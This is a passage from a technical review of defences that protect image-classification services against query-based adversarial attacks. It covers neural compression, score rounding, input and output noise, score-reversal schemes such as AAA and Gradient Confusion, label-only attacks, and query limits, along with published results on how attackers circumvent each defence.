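Image compression has also returned as a defence, with neural networks now replacing JPEG. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested several compressors in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy after ten steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. The attacks differ only in how they backpropagate through the compressor. One uses the compressor's own gradients, another treats the compressor as if it returned the image unchanged, and the third uses a U-Net trained to imitate the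 compressor.

| Compressor | No attack | Own gradients | Treated as unchanged | U-Net imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of masking. Its gradients don't help an attacker. When Räber and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, the attack's results barely changed. The same attack fooled the classifier on nearly every image when it used the U-Net's gradients.

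By contrast, CRDR's own gradients gave a stronger attack than either replacement, as one would expect if they were useful. CRDR can produce more or less realistic images, and at high realism it fills in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, that compression has removed. With 400 steps of PGD, accuracy fell to 19.2% at high realism and 7.7% at low realism. At a budget of 16/255, it fell to 1.3% and 0.3% respectively.

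Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes these defences harder to attack and that masking does not explain the effect, but some of their results complicate this. The loss around an image varied about six times as much with CRDR as without it, at both levels of realism, and they acknowledge that CRDR may mask gradients to some degree. At the largest budget, the U-Net's gradients sometimes worked better than CRDR's own. Placing CRDR in front of already robust classifiers also made them less accurate under attack. All of their adaptive attacks used PGD, so a query attack with wide probes on the complete system would be a useful independent check.

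## Defences that alter or withhold the scores

ZOO depends on the scores a service returns, and whoever runs the service can change them. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) distinguishes preprocessing, which alters the image before the model classifies it, from postprocessing, which alters the scores afterwards. Preprocessing sometimes changes the predicted label, which reduces accuracy. Postprocessing can leave every label unchanged, but then every adversarial example still fools the model.

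### Rounded scores

The simplest defence of this kind is to report fewer decimal places. Suppose a two-class model gives the leading class a score of 0.97, and the margin between the two log-scores has a slope of 2 with respect to one pixel. The leading score then changes at a rate of 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.029, per unit of margin. ZOO probes the pixel at 0.0001 either side of its current value, which gives scores of about 0.970006 and 0.969994. A service that reports four decimal places returns 0.9700 both times, so the estimated slope is zero.

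An attacker can get around this by probing with a larger step. In the example, a step of 0.0009 makes the two scores differ by 0.0001, which is enough to change the reported value. With a slope of 0.45, typical for CIFAR-10, the step has to be about 0.004, or one grey level. On Inception-v3, where a typical slope is 0.01, an attacker would need a step of 0.17 when probing one value at a time, but only about 0.0003 when shifting all 268,203 values up or down at random.

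Rounding causes more trouble for targeted attacks because ZOO's loss becomes infinite if the target's score rounds to zero, as the piano's would in the bagel attack. The attacker could instead start from a picture of a piano and gradually change it to look like the bagel. Aithal and Li (2021) report in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* that rounding does not perform well as a defence, and they recommend random noise.

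### Noise on the input

A service can add slight random noise to each image before classifying it. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, January 2021) reported that this neutralised most query attacks with little loss of accuracy. A few months later, *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise, ν, to the attacker's probing step, μ. For attacks that probe in random directions, the paper's upper bound on the number of queries grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². The bound is about six times its noise-free value when ν equals μ, and about 80,000 times that value when ν is 200 times μ.

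Defensive noise of 0.02 is 200 times ZOO's step of 0.0001. ZOO is also at a disadvantage because it changes one value at a time, while the noise changes all of them. In the earlier CIFAR-10 estimate, the loss changed by 25 per unit of L2 distance. At that rate, noise of 0.02 on every value gives each loss a random error of about 0.5, while the losses at ZOO's two probes differ by only 0.00009. If an attack instead moves every value by about 0.01 in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, the two losses typically differ by 0.5, which is as large as the error.

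Qin and colleagues ran three gradient-estimating attacks, including NES, with steps from 0.0001 to 0.05. The attacks generally failed more often as the step shrank relative to the noise. When the step and the noise were both 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But a wider step makes the gradient estimate less accurate, so an attacker can't widen it indefinitely. On ImageNet, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

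The attacker can also repeat each query and average the results. The average of many noisy losses approaches a smoothed version of the true loss, whose slope the attacker can follow. With noise of 0.02, a limit of 10,000 queries and ten repeats, Square Attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 30.1% to 12.1%. NES on ImageNet did slightly worse with repeats, because they left fewer queries for changing the image. Qin and colleagues argue that averaging has a limited effect, since their error bound contains a term that repeating queries doesn't remove. But this is an upper bound, so the actual error can be smaller.

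The strongest tests used a step and a number of repeats tuned to each attack. Against noise of 0.02, NES still fooled the network on 95% of CIFAR-10 images, and Square Attack on 88%. The noise also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 96.6% to 93.6%. Adding noise worked better on an adversarially trained network, which tolerates more of it. Noise of 0.05 reduced Square Attack's success on that network from 50% to 27%.

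### Noise on the scores

Noise added after classification doesn't have to pass through the network, so the defender can control its size directly. Aithal and Li (2021) found that on Inception-v3, an attack's random probes with a step of 0.00001 changed the target's score by an average of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is 200,000 times larger, yet it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. They calculated that it would increase the number of queries an attack needs by many orders of magnitude.

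That calculation depends heavily on the size of the probing step, which is a tenth of ZOO's. With a step of 0.01, the score changes roughly 1,000 times as much, so averaging out the noise takes about a millionth as many repeats. Aithal and Li reply that larger steps give less accurate slopes, but NES did well with a step of 0.01 in Qin and colleagues' tests.

A later version adds noise only where an attacker is likely to need accurate scores. To change a label, an attack has to pass through images for which no class has a high score, so *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) adds noise whenever the top score falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 and noise of 0.1, the success rate of targeted AutoZOOM attacks on ImageNet fell from 100% to zero, and that of NES fell from 100% to 8%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about one percentage point.

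A defence that adds noise only when the top score is below 0.3 adds none where two classes are nearly tied and the others score close to zero, because the top score there is about 0.5. The bagel attack would not have avoided the noise, since the bagel and the piano each scored only about 0.6% when the label changed. An untargeted attack might avoid it, because it can cross whichever boundary is easiest.

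Defences can also add noise inside the network. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add it to the outputs of intermediate layers and report that this helps against both score-based and label-only attacks.

### Scores that reverse the slope

Instead of hiding the slope of the scores with random noise, a defender can report a false slope. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Sizhe Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes AAA, which reverses the trend in the top logit's lead over the next-highest logit within fixed intervals. In the linear version, with intervals 6 wide, a true lead of 5 is reported as 1, a lead of 3 stays at 3, and a lead of 1 is reported as 5. As an attacker reduces the true lead within an interval, the reported lead grows, so the attack appears to be failing.

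ZOO would measure a slope of the right size but the wrong sign. Attacks that accept a change only if it lowers the reported lead get stuck near a true lead of 6, where the reported lead jumps from almost 0 to almost 12. ZOO doesn't check whether each step has helped, so it might cross the jump and continue in the wrong direction.

AAA produces the false lead by adjusting the logits in up to 100 small optimisation steps, which takes about 0.15 milliseconds per image. The same steps bring the top score closer to the model's actual chance of being right, and on CIFAR-10 they reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.5% to 2.5%. With changes of up to 8/255 and 2,500 queries per image, Square Attack left the undefended network with 0.09% accuracy, an adversarially trained one with 67.4%, and one defended by AAA with 80.6%.

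An attacker who suspects a reversal can search for changes that raise the reported lead. In tests with 100 queries, this reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3%. Sizhe Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, in which the reported lead follows a wave that alternately agrees with the true trend and opposes it. Against this version, searching for a higher reported lead left accuracy at 76.4%, close to the 78.3% left by the ordinary attack.

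Two teams weakened the wave defence with almost the same idea. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes the Pendulum attack, which lowers the reported lead until it makes no progress for ten iterations, then raises the lead until it gets stuck again, and keeps alternating. On CIFAR-10, this increased Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but successful attacks needed an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115. Fu and colleagues' version reduced accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%.

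Fu and colleagues then designed a defence that cuts each interval into narrow strips, so that an attacker has no long stretch to climb or descend. The reported lead rises with the true lead in alternate strips and falls as the true lead rises in the others. With one of their settings, true leads of 4.4, 3.6, 2.8 and 2.0 become 5.5, 1.3, 4.4 and 1.8. ZOO's probes usually fall within a single strip, so the attack would follow the true slope in one strip and a reversed slope in the next, and could hover at the border between them. Fu and colleagues report that their defence kept higher accuracy than AAA even under adaptive attacks.

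Such a defence has to limit how far it distorts the scores if they are to remain useful. Here, the reported lead never differs from the true one by more than the width of an interval. An attack that changes the lead by several intervals at once can therefore still detect the overall trend. With intervals 6 or 8 wide, however, many images have a lead too small to span several intervals.

### Random logit scaling

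Dashtbani and colleagues' own defence multiplies all the logits by a random positive number m before the softmax and draws a new m for every query. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. In the cat, dog and fox example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the cat's score is 0.51 if m is 0.5 and 0.99995 if m is 10.

ZOO's loss is the margin between logits, so it would also be multiplied by m. If the margin is 10 and m is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10, the loss has a standard deviation of about 27, which hides any difference that a tiny probe produces. The noise shrinks as the margin approaches zero, but most attacks start with a margin far from zero.

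With attacks limited to 10,000 queries, random scaling reduced Square Attack's success on one CIFAR-10 network from 100% to 43–60%, depending on the range of m. NES still succeeded on 73–79% of images. Averaging 100 queries for each candidate image raised Square Attack's success to 72–74%. The defence also makes the scores less reliable for ordinary users, as the gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0–4.5%.

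An attacker may be able to remove the randomness without averaging. If a model has at least three classes, the attacker can divide the gap between the first and second logits by the gap between the first and third. Both gaps contain the same m, so it cancels. For the cat, dog and fox, the ratio is 1/2 whatever m is, and it reaches zero when the dog's logit equals the cat's. The difference of logits ratio in white-box attacks uses the same idea. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled logits, so the calculation is straightforward, but their adaptive tests use averaging instead. If the service returns only softmax scores, a large m can make the losing scores round to zero, and the attacker has to repeat the query until m is small enough.

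### The Gradient Confusion Defense

The Gradient Confusion Defense, which Javeri and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the model's own gradients to choose misleading scores. For each query, it does the following:

1. Calculate how every logit changes with every pixel, and from this the true slope of the attacker's loss.
2. Search for altered scores that would make the loss appear to change in a direction as far as possible from the true one. The search allows the scores to change by a total of 0.5.
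3. Rescale the scores so that they add up to 1, and restore the original top label if it has changed.

On ImageNet, the search adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores, to save time. Repeating a query doesn't help the attacker, because the defence involves no randomness.

Javeri and colleagues compared it with four other defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with at most 1,000 queries per image. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

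| Defence | Square Attack, L2 | Square Attack, L∞ | Bandit attack, L∞ | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 99.4% | 98.0% | – |
| Input noise | 24.9% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 1.0 |
| Noise on logits | 21.0% | 64.1% | 47.7% | 0.6 |
| Random logit scaling | 12.8% | 47.3% | 25.1% | 0 |
| AAA, wave version | 9.8% | 43.4% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| Gradient Confusion | 4.2% | 30.7% | 28.1% | 0 |

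The attacks did not include ZOO, which would complete fewer than four iterations in 1,000 queries. The ranking also varied with the network. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Square Attack's L∞ version succeeded on 33.8% of images with Gradient Confusion and 26.7% with AAA.

The defence skews the attacker's direction but usually does not reverse it. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images, the apparent direction was on average 25° to 28° away from the true one, and on ten ImageNet images many angles were around 50°. A small step that is 28° off course makes 88% of the progress of a perfect step, and one that is 50° off makes 64%. Random search is affected more, since at 50° it would misjudge about 28% of its small trial changes. Even so, the angles alone don't seem large enough to explain why success fell so far.

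It is also unclear how well the defence would mislead ZOO. Gradient Confusion targets a loss equal to the top score minus the second score, whereas ZOO subtracts their logarithms, which gives the gap between the logits. To make its search manageable, the defence assumes that the altered logits change with the pixels in the same way as the original ones. If that were exactly true, ZOO would measure the correct slope of the gap for any pair of classes, however much the scores had changed. In practice the defence recalculates the scores for every query, so the assumption is only approximate, and the attack would have to be run to measure the effect.

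Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks, both based on Square Attack, against the vision transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet images. One averaged ten queries at a time, and the other was the Pendulum attack.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, wave version | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

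The paper does not specify whether the adaptive attacks limited the L2 or the L∞ distance. Without adaptation, Square Attack succeeded against Gradient Confusion on 12.4% of images under the L2 limit and 33.8% under the L∞ limit. If the adaptive attacks used L2, Pendulum more than doubled the success rate and averaging nearly doubled it. If they used L∞, both did worse than the unadapted attack, and Square Attack's highest success rate against the defence on this network is 33.8%, not 30.1%.

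L∞ seems more likely. Averaging identical answers from a defence without randomness only wastes queries, so it should not have raised success from 12.4% to 24.0%. In either case, neither attack was designed for Gradient Confusion, since Pendulum was designed for AAA and averaging for random defences.

The defence also distorts the scores that ordinary users receive. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the scores for each image changed by a total of 0.58 on average, which means that about 29 percentage points of confidence moved from some classes to others. The total change for the other four defences was 0.11 to 0.33. Classification also takes about 15% longer.

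### When the service returns only a label

A service can avoid giving false scores by returning only the label. ZOO then has nothing to measure, because its tiny probes almost never change the label. But some users need to know how confident the model is. A doctor, for example, may want to act only on confident predictions, and low confidence can reveal that an image is unlike anything in the training data.

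Attackers can still work with labels. Aithal and Li describe how a typical label-only attack, such as Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump, proceeds:

1. Start with an image that the model already labels as the attacker wants, such as a photograph of the target class.
2. Blend it with the original image, and search for the point where the label changes. Halving the interval ten times finds the point to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.
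3. Make small random changes around that point and see which of them keep the wanted label. These labels show which way the boundary runs.
4. Use this information to move closer to the original without losing the wanted label, then repeat.

A query that returns only a label gives the attacker less information than one that returns a list of scores. According to Sizhe Chen and colleagues, label-only attacks need thousands of queries to reach a useful success rate, while the best score-based attacks need dozens. Even the label-only attacks need far fewer queries than ZOO used on large images.

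AAA, random logit scaling, Gradient Confusion and Fu and colleagues' defence all keep the top label, so they don't affect label-only attacks. Noise can affect these attacks if it is strong enough to change labels. With a threshold of 0.3, Aithal and Li's defence reduced the success of targeted label-only attacks on ImageNet to zero, because such attacks make most of their queries close to a decision boundary, where noise can change the label. An attacker could respond by repeating each query and taking the most common label.

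Transfer attacks also remain possible, since Papernot and colleagues trained their substitute model using only the target's labels. An attacker with a suitable public model may not need to query the service until the adversarial image is finished.

### Query limits and near-duplicate detection

A service can limit how many queries each customer makes. With a limit of 1,000 a day, the untargeted ZOO attack on Inception-v3, which uses 384,000 queries, would take more than a year. A label-only attack that needs 5,000 queries would take five days, and a Square Attack that needs 130 would finish on the first day. A limit low enough to stop Square Attack would also stop a customer from sorting a few hundred photographs. Attackers can also get around the limit by opening several accounts, which honest customers rarely do.

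The service can also look for suspicious patterns in the queries. An attack sends many nearly identical images, and those sent by ZOO differ from each other in a single value, or in a small patch when the images are large. The service can keep a compact fingerprint of each image, compare new queries with old ones, and block an account that sends too many near-duplicates. Attackers can respond by spreading their queries across accounts or over time. Qin and colleagues point out that if the gaps between queries are long, the service has to keep a long history, which takes a lot of space to store and a lot of computation to search.

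Detection can also block customers who aren't attacking anything but submit near-duplicate images, such as consecutive video frames, burst photographs or successive edits of the same picture. A service that raises its threshold to avoid blocking them also lets attackers make more queries. Keeping a history of customers' uploads may also be a privacy problem.

Detecting attacks and altering scores can reinforce each other. If noise forces an attacker to send each image 100 times and average the scores, the repeats are easy to spot. Fu and colleagues note that detection in turn pushes attackers to use fewer queries, which makes averaging less attractive.

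### Protecting a service and protecting a model

Designers of these defences can reasonably reply that they never aimed to make the classifier robust. Chen and colleagues treat stopping score-based query attacks as a separate goal from improving a model's worst-case robustness, which they say AAA does not do. If the weights are secret and each attacker has only 1,000 queries, reducing Square Attack's success from 99% to 31% protects the service, even though every adversarial example still exists.

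That protection lasts only while those conditions hold. Someone who steals the weights can run the classifier without the altered scores and backpropagate through it. An attacker with a sealed copy of the whole system can't remove the defence, but can query it without limit and without anyone watching for duplicates. Sizhe Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can also make a standard robustness test misleading. They expect AAA to raise a model's accuracy under AutoAttack, making it look more robust than it is.

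A defender worried about both kinds of attacker can alter the scores of a model that is already robust. Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 against Square Attack with 2,500 queries and an L2 budget of 2.5. Accuracy was 25.2% with adversarial training alone, 63.5% with AAA alone and 73.7% with both. If the weights leaked, the adversarially trained network would still have some robustness of its own. However, the combination is less accurate on ordinary images, at 87.0% compared with 94.8% for AAA on a normally trained network.
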